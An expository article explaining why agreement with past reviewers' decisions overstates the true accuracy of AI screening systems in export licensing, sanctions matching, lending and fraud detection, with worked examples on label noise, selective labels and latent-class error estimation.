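# Why accuracy on past decisions overstates the reliability of AI screening in export control, credit, fraud and sanctions

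## What screening systems decide and what accuracy on past decisions measures

A screening system is a model or set of rules that sorts cases into those to clear, those to refuse or block, and those to refer to a person. Banks use these systems to look for fraudulent payments and to check customers against sanctions lists. Lenders use them on loan applications, and some governments use them or are considering them for export control. Older systems use hand-written rules or statistical scores, while some newer ones are language models that read a case file and write a decision with reasons. Before using a system, an organisation usually runs it on past cases and counts how often its decisions match the ones people made at the time. The percentage that match is often called accuracy.

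The software vendor SymphonyAI's case study *90% reduction in manual effort* (April 2026) reports that AI agents reviewing sanctions alerts at a major US financial institution agreed with its investigators in over 98% of cases. The vendor calls this evidence of "remarkable accuracy", but the figure measures agreement with the investigators, including any mistakes they made. If an investigator cleared someone who really was on a sanctions list, and the agents cleared the same person, that case counted as a success. The case study reports no independent check of whether the decisions were correct.

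*Applying AI to Restricted Party Screening for Export Compliance*, by Ansel, reports a similar figure of 99% accuracy on more than 62,000 alerts at a Fortune 500 manufacturer. Ansel is chief AI officer of KYG Trade, the firm that ran the pilot, and the tool's confidence levels drew on patterns in past decisions that experts had reviewed. Ansel does not say who determined the right answer for each alert, so the 99% could measure agreement with reviewers or some stronger test of accuracy. Other organisations advertise speed. Crosman (2026), in *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*, reports the Omaha bank's statement that AI agents halve the time it takes to research fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts. The time saved does not show how often the agents are wrong.

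### Four settings and the records they leave

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security licenses exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a report by the audit office of Congress, explains that the Departments of Defense, Energy and State can each recommend that the Bureau approve an application, deny it or return it without action. Disagreements go through a dispute process, and the Bureau then records one final determination. A model trained on these records would learn from that determination, but much of the information behind it is stored separately, in several classified and unclassified systems that the other departments cannot readily access. GAO recommended that Commerce give them ready access. The recommendation remains open, and Commerce told GAO in December 2025 that it planned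 no further response.

An export's true status is whether the goods went to a forbidden user or a forbidden use, and officials seldom find out. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* gives about 30,500 processed applications for calendar year 2025. In fiscal 2025 the Bureau made 54 checks before licensing and 1,786 after shipment, about six for every hundred applications. Reviews of the licensing decisions themselves can be rarer still. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says* summarises an inspector general's audit of licensing for China, in which auditors re-examined 76 of the 17,801 applications the Bureau had approved over five years and found the licensing officers' actions adequate.

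Licensing depends on classification, or deciding which entry on the control list covers an item. *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, a 2026 brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), urges the Bureau to pilot language models for this task. IAPS considers no errors acceptable. It also notes that checking a classification takes as much effort as making one, so a model saves labour only if it is at least as reliable as a licensing officer. Applying that standard requires knowing how reliable officers are, which a model's agreement with them does not measure. *Learning from South Korea* (Stanley-Lockman, 2018) describes an earlier effort to automate this work, a system in development from 2012 that compares nuclear export documents with one another so that officials treat similar cases alike.

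*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) describes the usual sanctions-screening process. Software compares customers with the sanctions lists, mainly by name, and raises an alert for any close match. Almost all of these alerts concern innocent people. A level-1 analyst compares the customer's name and date of birth with the list entry, then either discounts the alert or escalates it to a level-2 investigator. The bank breaches sanctions law if the analyst discounts a listed person, and pays for some extra investigation if the analyst escalates an innocent customer.

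Lending and payment fraud leave better evidence. A lender learns whether its borrowers repay, and a bank hears from customers who notice payments they never made. But this evidence arrives late and mainly covers the loans and payments that the lender or bank approved.

| Setting | Who decides | Record | When the true status emerges | Who bears a miss | Who bears a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
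| Export licensing | Commerce, with Defense, Energy and State | Approve, deny or return without action | After an end-use check or an investigation; often never | The public, through harm to national security | Exporter and buyer |
| Lending | Lender's staff or scoring model | Approval or refusal; repayments on approved loans | Months or years later, for approved loans | Lender | Applicant; lender, through lost interest |
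| Payment fraud | Bank or payment firm, mostly by machine | Allow or block; customer disputes | Days or weeks later, if the customer complains | Customer, merchant or bank | Customer and merchant |
| Sanctions matching | Level-1 analyst, then level-2 investigator | Discount or escalate, with a reason | Seldom, once an analyst has discounted the alert | Bank, through legal liability; the public | Innocent customer; bank, through extra work |

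### Three possible right answers

To score a system, testers need a label for each case, which is the answer they treat as right. The label can be the historical decision (what a person or earlier system decided), the true status (whether the case was a violation, fraud, match or default), or the decision that today's rules require. Readers can't tell from an accuracy figure alone which label the testers used.

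Past decisions differ from true status wherever reviewers made mistakes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), a paper on automated decisions in courts, hospitals, welfare offices and finance, treats past decisions (D) and outcomes (Y) as separate variables. An organisation that has kept only D can test a screening system only against past decisions.

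Even a correct past decision can be the wrong guide to a new one if the rules have since changed. US policy on advanced chips changed at least twice in 2026. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) switched certain chips for China and Macau to case-by-case review. The Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule due to take effect on 19 November, added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. It exempts chips for US-headquartered companies that meet reporting conditions. A model that reproduces the decisions of 2025 may now give the wrong answer on such shipments.

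The correct decision can also differ from the true status even when the rules don't change. The bank policy in Huyut's study lets an analyst discount an alert only on clear evidence that the customer is not the listed person. If a customer happens to share a name and date of birth with a listed person, and nothing else in the file distinguishes the two, the correct decision is to escalate, even though the true status is "no match".

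Huyut's results depended on this distinction. The study used 12,200 invented customer records, 1,200 of them based on real entries from the UK and EU sanctions lists with varied spellings and dates, so each customer's true status was known from the start. Three language models and a simple rule that applied the policy's date-of-birth test then sorted the alerts. Among listed persons who had raised an alert, the models failed to escalate 1.5% to 2.2%, and the rule 1.8%. The models therefore passed the safety test Huyut had registered in advance, which required them to be no more than 2 percentage points worse than the rule.

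Huyut then found a programming error that had given 21 of the listed persons dates of birth that conflicted with the list. Their true status required escalation but the policy required a discount, so the rule's correct applications of the policy were counted as misses. With the 21 removed, the rule missed nobody, the models missed 1.6% to 2.2%, and none of the models passed the safety test.

### The basic measures

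An invented example illustrates the definitions. A bank has 1,000 past alerts, and an outside investigation has since established that 20 are violations and the rest are not. Real banks rarely have such complete information. The bank's reviewers flagged 30 alerts, and the model also flags 30, though not the same 30.

| True status | Reviewers' decision | Model flags | Model clears |
|---|---|---|---|
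| Violation | Flag | 11 | 1 |
| Violation | Clear | 1 | 7 |
| Legitimate | Flag | 9 | 9 |
| Legitimate | Clear | 9 | 953 |

If we ignore the reviewers and add up the rows by true status, we get the confusion matrix, the standard four-way count of a model's answers. The model flags 12 violations and clears 8, which are its misses. It flags 18 legitimate cases, which are its false alarms, and clears 962. The usual measures follow:

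- The base rate is the share of all cases that truly are violations: 20 of 1,000, or 2%.
- The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the model gives the same answer as the reviewers: 11 + 7 + 9 + 953 = 980 of 1,000, or 98.0%.
- True accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's answer matches the true status: 12 + 962 = 974 of 1,000, or 97.4%.
- Recall is the share of true violations that the model flags: 12 of 20, or 60%.
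- Precision is the share of flagged cases that truly are violations: 12 of 30, or 40%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate cases that the model flags: 18 of 980, or 1.8%.

A model can therefore have an agreement rate like SymphonyAI's and a recall of 60%. Seven of the eight violations the model missed count as agreement because the reviewers also cleared them. The one violation that the model caught and the reviewers overlooked counts as disagreement. If the model caught more violations that the reviewers it learned from had overlooked, its agreement rate would fall.

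Measuring recall instead of accuracy does not help if the label stays the same. Without the outside investigation, testers could still compute recall against the reviewers' flags and would get 20 of 30, or 67%. That is a fair measure of how well the model matches the reviewers' suspicions. It is higher than the true recall of 60% here, but with other numbers it could be lower.

Both kinds of accuracy also depend on how unevenly the cases are split between outcomes. A system that cleared all 1,000 alerts would agree with the reviewers 97.0% of the time. Its true accuracy would be 98.0%, higher than the model's, but its recall would be zero. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports that the Bureau approved 85% of nearly 38,000 export license applications in fiscal 2023, so a program that approved everything would have matched about 85% of the decisions.

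Even when an accuracy figure of 99% is correct, it counts every error equally, although compliance officers would not. Huyut's counts imply that gemma-4-31b, the model with the fewest misses, correctly classified 99.1% of the 2,770 customers whose alerts were included in the score. Its 24 errors consisted of clearing 17 listed people and escalating 7 innocent customers.

### The random hold-out test

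In the standard procedure, testers start with past cases and the decisions made on them. They set aside a random portion, perhaps a fifth, and fit the model on the rest. The model then answers the held-out cases without access to the decisions, and the testers compare its answers with those decisions. FTI Consulting's *Beyond Speculation* describes the training step for sanctions work, where a predictive model learns from past decisions how to classify alerts. A ready-made language model may need no fitting, in which case the testers only score its answers.

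Testing a model on held-out cases guards against memorisation, because a model flexible enough to store its training cases could score perfectly on them and be useless on new ones. If future cases and reviewers resemble past ones, the score on held-out cases is a good estimate of how often the model will agree with future reviewers.

Organisations like to test screening models against past decisions because the labels already exist, so the test takes little work. At SymphonyAI's client, a single investigation could take 100 minutes or more, and at that pace a fresh review of 1,000 alerts would take about 1,700 hours of skilled work. The vendor's agents got through more than 300 alerts an hour, so comparing their results with decisions already on file takes an afternoon. The test also doesn't affect live cases, so if the model is bad, no sanctioned person receives money and no honest applicant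 loses a loan.

Because the held-out cases are drawn at random, however, they resemble the training cases in everything except identity. The same reviewers decided both sets under the same rules and with the same blind spots, and the same earlier filter determined which cases were recorded. In Huyut's experiment, the basic name-matching software raised no alert for 31% of the listed people whose Arabic-origin names appeared in Turkish spelling. People missed this way never enter a file of past alerts, so accuracy measured on that file cannot account for them.

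A random sample also reflects the ordinary mix of work, which may not be the work the organisation wants help with. IAPS observes that items the Bureau handles regularly already have settled classifications, and that the requests needing real thought concern rare or ambiguous items. It therefore recommends a benchmark built around edge cases, with the datasheets and letters that applicants send. When IAPS informally put a handful of questions to Claude Opus 4.8, the model sometimes relied on hints in their wording.

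Vendors usually build and test their products on cases other than the buyer's. Liu and colleagues warn that many practitioners therefore cannot rely on vendors' performance figures. In their starkest example, the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital warning system, missed 67% of patients with sepsis in an external validation, while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients.

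## Errors in the past decisions that models are tested against

A hold-out test measures how often a model agrees with reviewers' past decisions. To work out the model's true accuracy from this, an organisation also needs to know how often its reviewers were right, and few organisations do. Even then, the two numbers alone give only a range for the true accuracy.

### How far agreement can be from accuracy

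When a decision has only two possible answers, such as approve or refuse, the model and the reviewers are both right or both wrong where they agree, and exactly one of them is right where they disagree. If h is the share of cases that the reviewers got right, the model's true accuracy is therefore h, plus the share of cases in which the model is right and the reviewers are wrong, minus the share in which the reviewers are right and the model is wrong. Those two shares add up to the disagreement rate, 1 − g, where g is the agreement rate.

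In the worst case every disagreement is a new mistake, and true accuracy is h − (1 − g), or g + h − 1. In the best case the disagreements correct as many mistakes as possible. If g is higher than h, the model disagrees too rarely to correct them all, and its accuracy can reach only h + (1 − g). If g is lower than h, the model can correct every mistake, but it still has h − g disagreements left over, and those must be new mistakes. Both results can be written as 1 − |g − h|, so:

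g + h − 1 ≤ true accuracy ≤ 1 − |g − h|

If a model agrees with reviewers 97% of the time and the reviewers are right 90% of the time, its true accuracy is between 87% and 93%, not 97%. The model must also have repeated at least seven in ten of the reviewers' mistakes, because they were wrong in 10% of cases and it disagreed with them in only 3%.

| Reviewers are right in | True accuracy if agreement is 97% | True accuracy if agreement is 90% |
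|---|---|---|
| 99% of cases | 96% to 98% | 89% to 91% |
| 95% of cases | 92% to 98% | 85% to 95% |
| 90% of cases | 87% to 93% | 80% to 100% |
| 80% of cases | 77% to 83% | 70% to 90% |

A model that agrees with reviewers on 97% of decisions is within three percentage points of their accuracy, whether that is high or low. High agreement therefore indicates high accuracy only if there is separate reason to trust the reviewers. SymphonyAI's figure of 98% puts its agents within about two points of the accuracy of the client's investigators, which is unknown.

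The overall figures also don't show which mistakes the reviewers made. Suppose a licensing office receives 10,000 applications and should refuse 500 of them. Its reviewers catch 70% of those 500 and wrongly refuse 3% of the other 9,500. They therefore approve 150 bad applications, refuse 285 good ones, and get 95.65% of their decisions right.

| Model | Agreement with reviewers | True accuracy | Bad applications approved | Good applications refused |
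|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect copy of the reviewers | 100% | 95.65% | 150 | 285 |
| Perfect judge | 95.65% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Program that approves everything | 93.65% | 95% | 500 | 0 |

A buyer who chose by agreement with the reviewers' decisions would pick the copy over the perfect judge. The perfect judge's agreement score would differ by only two points from that of a program that approves everything, and its recall would be only 55% when measured against the reviewers' 635 refusals.

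### Random and shared mistakes

Statisticians call errors of this kind label noise. How much harm they do depends on whether reviewers make them at random or share them.

If the errors are random, the 150 misses are lapses. Each bad application has a 30% chance of reaching a tired or hurried reviewer who approves it, when a colleague would probably have refused it. If the errors are shared, all 150 might involve one type of front company that nobody in the office recognises. The reviewers' accuracy is 95.65% in both cases.

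A model can average out random errors. If the file contains enough to tell bad applications from good ones, the model learns that reviewers refused about 70% of the applications that look bad, predicts refusal for all of them, and catches all 500. It then decides every application correctly, but its agreement rate with the reviewers is only 95.65%. If the reviewers' errors are shared, the same software learns that they always approved this type of front company, and it approves them too. If the wrongful refusals also follow a pattern, its agreement rate approaches 100%, which is higher than that of the model that made no errors.

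*Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) proves that, under certain conditions on the label errors, a classifier that predicts the noisy labels nearly as well as possible also predicts the true labels nearly as well as possible. Roughly, the correct label has to remain the more common one for each kind of case, and shared errors break that condition.

If reviewers' errors are random, a model's true accuracy can also be calculated from how often it agrees with them. If the model's true accuracy is a, the reviewers' accuracy is h, and their errors are independent of the model's, then the agreement rate is g = ah + (1 − a)(1 − h), because the two agree when both are right or both are wrong. It follows that a = (g + h − 1) / (2h − 1). With reviewers who are right 90% of the time, an agreement rate of 82% implies a true accuracy of 90%. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations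 in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) proves a related theorem for errors that occur at fixed rates within each true class, and presents it as a reason to trust accuracy as a metric.

But under this formula, agreement can't exceed h if reviewers are right more than half the time. If a model agrees with 90%-accurate reviewers 97% of the time, its mistakes can't be independent of theirs.

### Can a model outperform the people it learned from?

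There is good evidence from hiring that it can. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports a field experiment at a large company recruiting software engineers. The company fitted a model to several hundred thousand past applications to predict which applicants had received job offers. The model then scored about 40,000 new applicants and gave roughly 800 of them at least a 10% chance of an offer. Half of these, chosen at random, were guaranteed an interview, and the others went through the usual human screening. Neither the interviewers nor the applicants knew about the experiment.

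Applicants whom the model chose but human screeners would have rejected were 14% more likely to pass the interviews than applicants both would have chosen. They were also 18% more likely to accept an offer. The gains came from people whom screeners had judged inconsistently, such as graduates of less prestigious colleges and applicants without a referral.

Cowgill's theory explains why inconsistency helped. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of unreferred applicants would pass an interview, compared with 10% of referred ones, but screeners prefer referrals. From each pair of one referred and one unreferred applicant, a screener picks one to interview. If chance leads screeners to pick the unreferred applicant in 20% of pairs, the records show offers to 12% of unreferred applicants (0.2 × 0.6) and 8% of referred ones (0.8 × 0.1). A model that selects applicants by these rates picks the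 unreferred ones and corrects the screeners' bias.

If the screeners do so in only 10% of pairs, the rates are 6% and 9%, and the model picks the referred applicant every time. It then does worse than the screeners, who chose the better applicant one time in ten. Cowgill proves both results in general, and adds that a model fits past decisions relatively poorly in the settings where it most reduces bias. An engineer who selects projects by their score on past data would therefore pass over the most useful ones.

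I would be cautious about carrying this over to screening, because the hiring model had information that many screening systems lack.

The label in the hiring example was a job offer, which applicants got only after passing interviews with people who hadn't screened their résumés. Without the interviews, the records would show only that screeners chose referred applicants 80% of the time, and the model would copy that preference. When an analyst discounts a sanctions alert, the decision gets no comparable check. A model trained on such decisions can average out analysts' occasional lapses, but it can't detect a mistake they make habitually.

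Reviewers can agree with one another and still be wrong. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, studied a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, where the outcome is missing for calls that staff decided not to investigate. They filled in missing outcomes by treating the staff's decision as correct wherever staff almost always decided the same way. This is reasonable when experts agree because they know something, but a shared misconception produces the same consistency, and the paper leaves that possibility to future work.

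### What money-laundering labels record

Financial firms that suspect laundering file a suspicious activity report with the authorities. Models usually learn from these reports because court-confirmed cases are scarce. The 148 laundering cases in *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (Goldar, Sandve and Jullum, 2026) are claims that Fremtind, a Norwegian insurer, both refused and reported. A search of Norwegian court records found no prosecution of a Fremtind customer for laundering.

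The strength of the evidence varies widely. In one case, an identifier in the electronics of a sports car worth about $80,000 matched a vehicle reported stolen. In another, a customer claimed for a $2,000 television. The insurer, Fremtind, established that the purchase was genuine, but a company had bought the television, and the customer couldn't show that the company had properly transferred it to him. Fremtind reported him, and his case has the same label as the sports car case.

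Missed laundering is harder to see because Fremtind settles 99.9% of claims without an investigation, and the study counts those claims as legitimate. The study's best model placed nearly two-thirds of the laundering cases among the 2% to 6% of claims it ranked most suspicious. That is useful to an insurer that wants to direct its investigators consistently, but it only measures how well the model predicts Fremtind's suspicions. Experience may not make such suspicions more accurate. Goldar and colleagues cite work by Ogbeide and colleagues (2023) in which experienced anti-money-laundering staff did no better than novices when their judgments were compared with court outcomes.

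Östman, Callisen and colleagues (2025), who developed the AMLGENTEX simulator with Swedish banks, explain how errors get into these labels. Investigators who face many false alarms report some customers out of caution. Authorities seldom tell a bank what became of its reports, so the bank can't correct its mistakes. Investigators may also suspect an account merely because it has dealt with a suspicious one.

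The simulator can add errors at random, or concentrate them on accounts in a particular laundering scheme or on the neighbours of launderers. With enough data, a model can average out the random errors. But if investigators regularly report the neighbours, the model will learn to treat contact with a launderer as evidence of guilt. Östman and colleagues don't estimate how common each type of error is in real banks.

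A simulation can show how much a test leaves out, because its designer knows which payments are criminal. *KONTOGRAPH* (Abolfadl, 2026) simulated about 1.56 million payments, 2,995 of them criminal. A criminal payment received a confirmed label only if an older rule-based system flagged it and an investigator agreed. Only 14.5% of the criminal payments received one. Schemes designed to evade detection were confirmed at about half the rate of ordinary ones. This is a shared error, because the rules repeatedly miss the same schemes.

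The test set held 303,129 payments, of which 44 had a confirmed criminal label. At the simulation's overall crime rate, it would have contained about 580 criminal payments. Abolfadl reports that the best model caught 91% of the confirmed cases, or 40 of the 44, at 200 alerts a day. That percentage leaves out the other 540 or so criminal payments, and if the model flags any of them, the test counts those as false alarms. The 14.5% depends on how Abolfadl set up the simulation, so it doesn't estimate the figure for real banks, which can't measure their own this way.

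### How US export licensing decisions came about

Some records of export licensing decisions don't reflect anyone's view of the export. Officials at the reviewing departments told GAO that they had at times recommended denial solely to trigger the dispute process, which would give them more information about the application. A model trained on departments' recommendations would treat these requests for information as judgments that the export was dangerous.

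The recorded terms of a licence can also be misleading. Defense officials said the Bureau of Industry and Security had removed conditions that the departments had agreed on from seven licences. The Bureau acknowledged removing conditions from five, and said those conditions repeated the exporter's assurances or didn't apply to the transaction.

The departments probably share some errors because they have limited access to the Bureau's files. Energy officials told GAO that they don't always know when the Bureau has a report on the risk that a foreign party to a deal poses. Reviewers who lack the same report will tend to make the same mistake, and so will a model that reads only the files they had. GAO doesn't say how many decisions were wrong as a result.

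The audit of China licences was more favourable. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024) reports that auditors reviewed 76 approved applications and found no approval that broke the regulations. They checked, among other things, that each file was complete, that the classification fitted the item's description, that the stated use was normal for such an item, and that the buyer was allowed to receive it.

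This is evidence that licensing officers followed the rules, but a buyer who lied plausibly about the intended use could pass all these checks. The auditors sampled no refusals, so they couldn't tell whether officers had turned down legitimate exports. The sample was also small. If 3% of approvals had broken the rules, a simple random sample of 76 would contain no violations about one time in ten.

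### Repeated review

An organisation can measure random error by giving the same files to several reviewers who can't see one another's answers. Kahneman and colleagues, whom Cowgill cites, call this a noise audit. Cowgill also lists studies that found extensive variation between professionals in criminal sentencing, patent examination, auditing and property valuation. The same method would suit loan files, sanctions alerts and licence applications.

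A high disagreement rate between reviewers shows that some of their decisions are wrong, but a low rate doesn't show that few are, because reviewers can make the same mistakes. Two reviewers who are each wrong on 10% of files will disagree on 18% of files if their errors are independent, but on none if their errors are identical.

Repeated review can also produce better labels. Suppose the licensing office in the earlier example gives every application to three independent reviewers and follows the majority. Wrongful refusals fall from 285 to about 25, because two reviewers rarely refuse the same good application by chance. Missed bad applications fall only from 150 to 108, because each reviewer has a 30% chance of missing one. If all three reviewers miss the same applications, all 150 remain, and the office has paid for three times as much work. Blind re-review can also serve as a test before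 deployment.

### Estimating reviewers' errors without knowing the truth

Latent-class models let statisticians estimate error rates even when nobody knows the true status of any case. They treat the true status as a hidden category and infer it from the pattern of answers. Dawid and Skene published a version in 1979 that suits reviewers with overlapping caseloads. It starts with a guess at each case's true status, such as the majority answer, and uses these guesses to estimate each reviewer's error rates. It then revises the guesses, giving more weight to the more reliable reviewers, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

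Hui and Walter's method, from 1980, needs only two reviewers or tests, but it requires two groups of cases. Slote and Lee (2024), in *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data*, apply it to machine-learning classifiers. Let θ be the base rate in one group, r₁ and r₂ the two reviewers' recall, and f₁ and f₂ their false-alarm rates. The share of cases that both reviewers flag is then:

θr₁r₂ + (1 − θ)f₁f₂

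Similar equations give the shares of cases that only the first reviewer flags, only the second flags, and neither flags. Because the four shares add up to 100%, one group of cases provides only three independent facts, too few to find five unknowns. A second group with a different base rate provides three more facts and adds only one unknown, its own base rate. The resulting six facts are usually enough to find all six unknowns.

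For example, suppose one reviewer has a recall of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 3%, and the other has 80% and 5%. The share of cases flagged by both reviewers will be 2.9% in an office where the base rate is 5%, and 11.3% where it is 20%. An analyst sees only percentages like these and infers the error rates from them.

*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* sets out the method's three assumptions. The base rates must differ between the groups, each test must have the same error rates in both groups, and the tests' errors must be independent among cases with the same true status. An organisation with only one group of cases can use the approach in *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data* (2022), which needs two classifiers and a single unlabelled dataset. With one group, the data alone can't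 determine all five unknowns, so the answer depends partly on the analyst's prior assumptions.

Independence is the hardest assumption to defend in screening, because a well-hidden front company is likely to fool both reviewers. Using the screening model as the second reviewer makes shared errors even more likely if the model learned from the first reviewer's decisions. Slote and Lee suggest checking independence with a standard goodness-of-fit test. But with two reviewers and two groups, all six facts from the data are needed to estimate the six unknowns, which leaves none to test the fit.

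Having more reviewers makes it possible to test whether their errors are independent, but the usual checks work badly. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four medical tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. They then fitted 504,000 datasets with a model that wrongly assumed the tests' errors were independent. The model typically overstated the recall of the two related tests by about 9 percentage points, and in some settings by nearly 40. Standard checks identified the related pair only 10% to 12% of the time, and wrongly flagged the two unrelated tests in 50% to 65% of cases.

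Even so, ignoring reviewer error can be a serious mistake. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated results from five medical tests. When they treated one imperfect test as perfect, as a hold-out test treats past decisions, the other tests appeared to raise far more false alarms than they did, whether or not the tests shared errors. Keddie and colleagues recommend models that allow for shared errors even when analysts are unsure that there are any, because the extra flexibility reduces precision only slightly.

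Latent-class models need at least one test whose errors differ from those of the others. If every reviewer approves the same 150 front companies, their answers on those applications match their answers on legitimate ones, so the model will classify all 150 as legitimate. Detecting such errors requires information from outside the review, such as an inspection of where the goods ended up or the stolen-vehicle record that exposed Fremtind's sports car.

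## Cases whose outcome was never observed

Lenders can label a past application by whether the borrower repaid, rather than by a reviewer's opinion, but only if they made the loan. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) describes this kind of data, in which earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. Its main example is bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant returns for a hearing only if the judge releases them. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces a closely related problem in medicine, verification bias, back to 1983. It arises when doctors give the definitive test for a disease only to selected patients. Liu and colleagues consider selective labels pervasive wherever earlier decisions screen people in or out.

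A lender that tests a new model on its past loans leaves out everyone it refused. It then uses the model on all applicants, including people like those it refused. Drawing the test cases at random doesn't help, because the lender can draw them only from the loans it made.

### What is missing in each setting

Lenders can lack repayment outcomes for most applications. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 2012 records of 390,644 applications to LendingClub, a US online lender. LendingClub turned down 337,277 of them (86%), so those applications have no repayment outcome.

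When a bank blocks a payment, no money moves and no customer disputes the charge, so the bank doesn't learn whether the payment was fraudulent. Developers of fraud models sometimes use a substitute label. In tests of *SR-Fraud* (2026), a fraud-detection system built on a language model, the substitute led to the release of the same group of payments as the true labels did. The paper still cautions that this match doesn't show whether any particular blocked payment was fraudulent.

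Sanctions screening has the opposite gap, because investigators look into escalated alerts but hardly anyone reopens discounted ones. A test on investigated alerts can therefore measure how many of the innocent customers in those alerts a model would escalate, but not how often it clears listed people whom the analysts also cleared.

Export licensing officials seldom check where approved goods end up, and nobody can find out where a refused shipment would have gone, because the export never takes place. In sanctions screening, a bank could still reopen a dismissed alert and establish who the customer was.

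### How refusals distort a default rate

Suppose a lender tests a new scorecard, a model that turns an application into a credit score, on its past applicants. The scorecard would accept 600 of them. The lender had accepted 500 of those 600, and 20 defaulted. It had refused the other 100, of whom 25 would have defaulted if they had received loans.

| Applicants the new scorecard accepts | Number | Defaults | Default rate |
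|---|---|---|---|
| Formerly accepted | 500 | 20, all observed | 4% |
| Formerly refused | 100 | 25, none observed | 25% |
| Total | 600 | 45 | 7.5% |

The lender's records contain only the first row, so the test gives a default rate of 4%. If the lender sets its interest rates based on that figure, it will have nearly twice as many defaults as it planned for.

Some of the people the new scorecard accepts are people the lender used to refuse. The size of the error is their share of everyone accepted, multiplied by the difference between their default rate and that of the others. Here the share is one sixth and the difference is 21 percentage points, so the error is 3.5 points. A scorecard that accepted only people the lender used to accept would have no such error. The test is therefore least reliable for the models that would change the lender's decisions most.

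It can also lead the lender to pick the wrong model. Suppose a rival scorecard accepts 600 people, all of whom the lender had already accepted, and 30 of them defaulted. Its recorded and true default rates are both 5%. A lender that relied on its records would prefer the first scorecard, whose recorded default rate is 4% but whose true rate is 7.5%.

The error can also go the other way. If the lender had refused the 100 applicants out of prejudice, and only 2 of them would have defaulted, the true rate would be 22 in 600, or 3.7%. The test would then make the new scorecard look slightly worse than it is.

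### Why the outcomes are missing

Whether the lender can correct its estimate depends on why it refused those 100 people. Statisticians call outcomes missing at random if, among applicants with the same recorded details, the people the lender refused would have defaulted as often as the people it accepted. The term doesn't mean that the lender refused people by chance. With A for acceptance, D for default and X for the recorded details, the condition is:

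P(A | X, D) = P(A | X)

This means that among applicants with the same information in their files, those who would default are as likely to have been accepted as those who would not. Suppose the files record recent job changes, and the old scorecard refused most applicants who had just changed jobs but accepted a few. If those few defaulted at 25%, the lender can apply that rate to the 100 it refused and get the true figure of 7.5%.

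Outcomes are missing not at random if the lender acted on something that bears on repayment but isn't in the file. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a County Court Judgment, a British court's ruling that someone owes a debt. A loan officer who learns of one may refuse an applicant whom the scorecard would accept. If 100 refused applicants all had judgments that their files don't mention, and 25 of them would have defaulted, their files could still match those of accepted applicants, only 4% of whom defaulted. The lender would then expect 4 defaults among the 100 instead of 25. More data on accepted applicants wouldn't correct the estimate, because those with matching files had no judgments against them.

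It is hard to tell from the records which situation applies, because they lack the facts that would settle it. Kozodoi and colleagues consider it plausible that outcomes are missing at random where a lender always follows its scorecard and documents every change to it. The assumption fails if staff override the scorecard for reasons they don't record. It can also fail if an older scorecard used information that the lender is no longer allowed to use, for example because of new privacy rules.

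Export licensing probably fails this condition too, because some of the information used in its decisions is held in classified systems outside the application file. In payment fraud, an older model may have blocked payments using data that its successor doesn't have. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses newer models' scores to judge payments that an older system blocked, and warns that in such cases the method can carry over the older system's bias.

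Even if outcomes are missing at random, the lender needs to have accepted some people who resemble those it refused. In LendingClub's 2014 records, the lowest credit score among funded applicants was 662, and about 66% of declined applicants scored below that (Bücker 2026, *The price of a weak shadow variable*). Any estimate of how those applicants would have repaid has to extrapolate from people with higher scores.

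### A lender that accepted almost everyone

To measure the error, researchers need a lender that also lent to people it would normally refuse. *Sample selection bias in credit scoring models* (Banasik, Crook and Thomas, 2003) used data from a credit supplier that occasionally accepted almost every applicant and noted which ones it would normally have turned away.

A model trained only on applicants who met the supplier's usual threshold predicted repayment for all applicants almost as well as a model trained on everyone. In *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection*, Banasik and Crook (2007) suggest that this was because the supplier's ordinary records already contained plenty of bad payers to learn from. The supplier normally accepted about two-thirds of applicants, and nearly 30% of those turned out to be bad payers.

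The results were worse when the researchers imitated a stricter lender. Banasik and Crook ranked 9,668 applicants from England and Wales by creditworthiness, using a score they had fitted to Scottish applicants, and divided them into five equal groups. They built a model on the safest group alone. It correctly classified 89.3% of held-out applicants from that group, but only 70.2% of held-out applicants from all five groups. Approving everyone would have been nearly as accurate, since 66.6% of the applicants in that second test repaid.

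Even the 89.3% accuracy in the safest group was barely better than the result of approving everyone. The held-out part of that group contained 645 people, of whom 575 repaid, and the model classified 576 of the 645 correctly.

Most of the fall from 89.3% to 70.2% came from the choice of test cases. A model built on all five groups correctly classified 73.7% of the full range of applicants, so training on the safest group alone accounts for about 3.5 percentage points of the fall. The other 15.6 points arose because nearly everyone in the safest group repays, which makes them easier to classify correctly.

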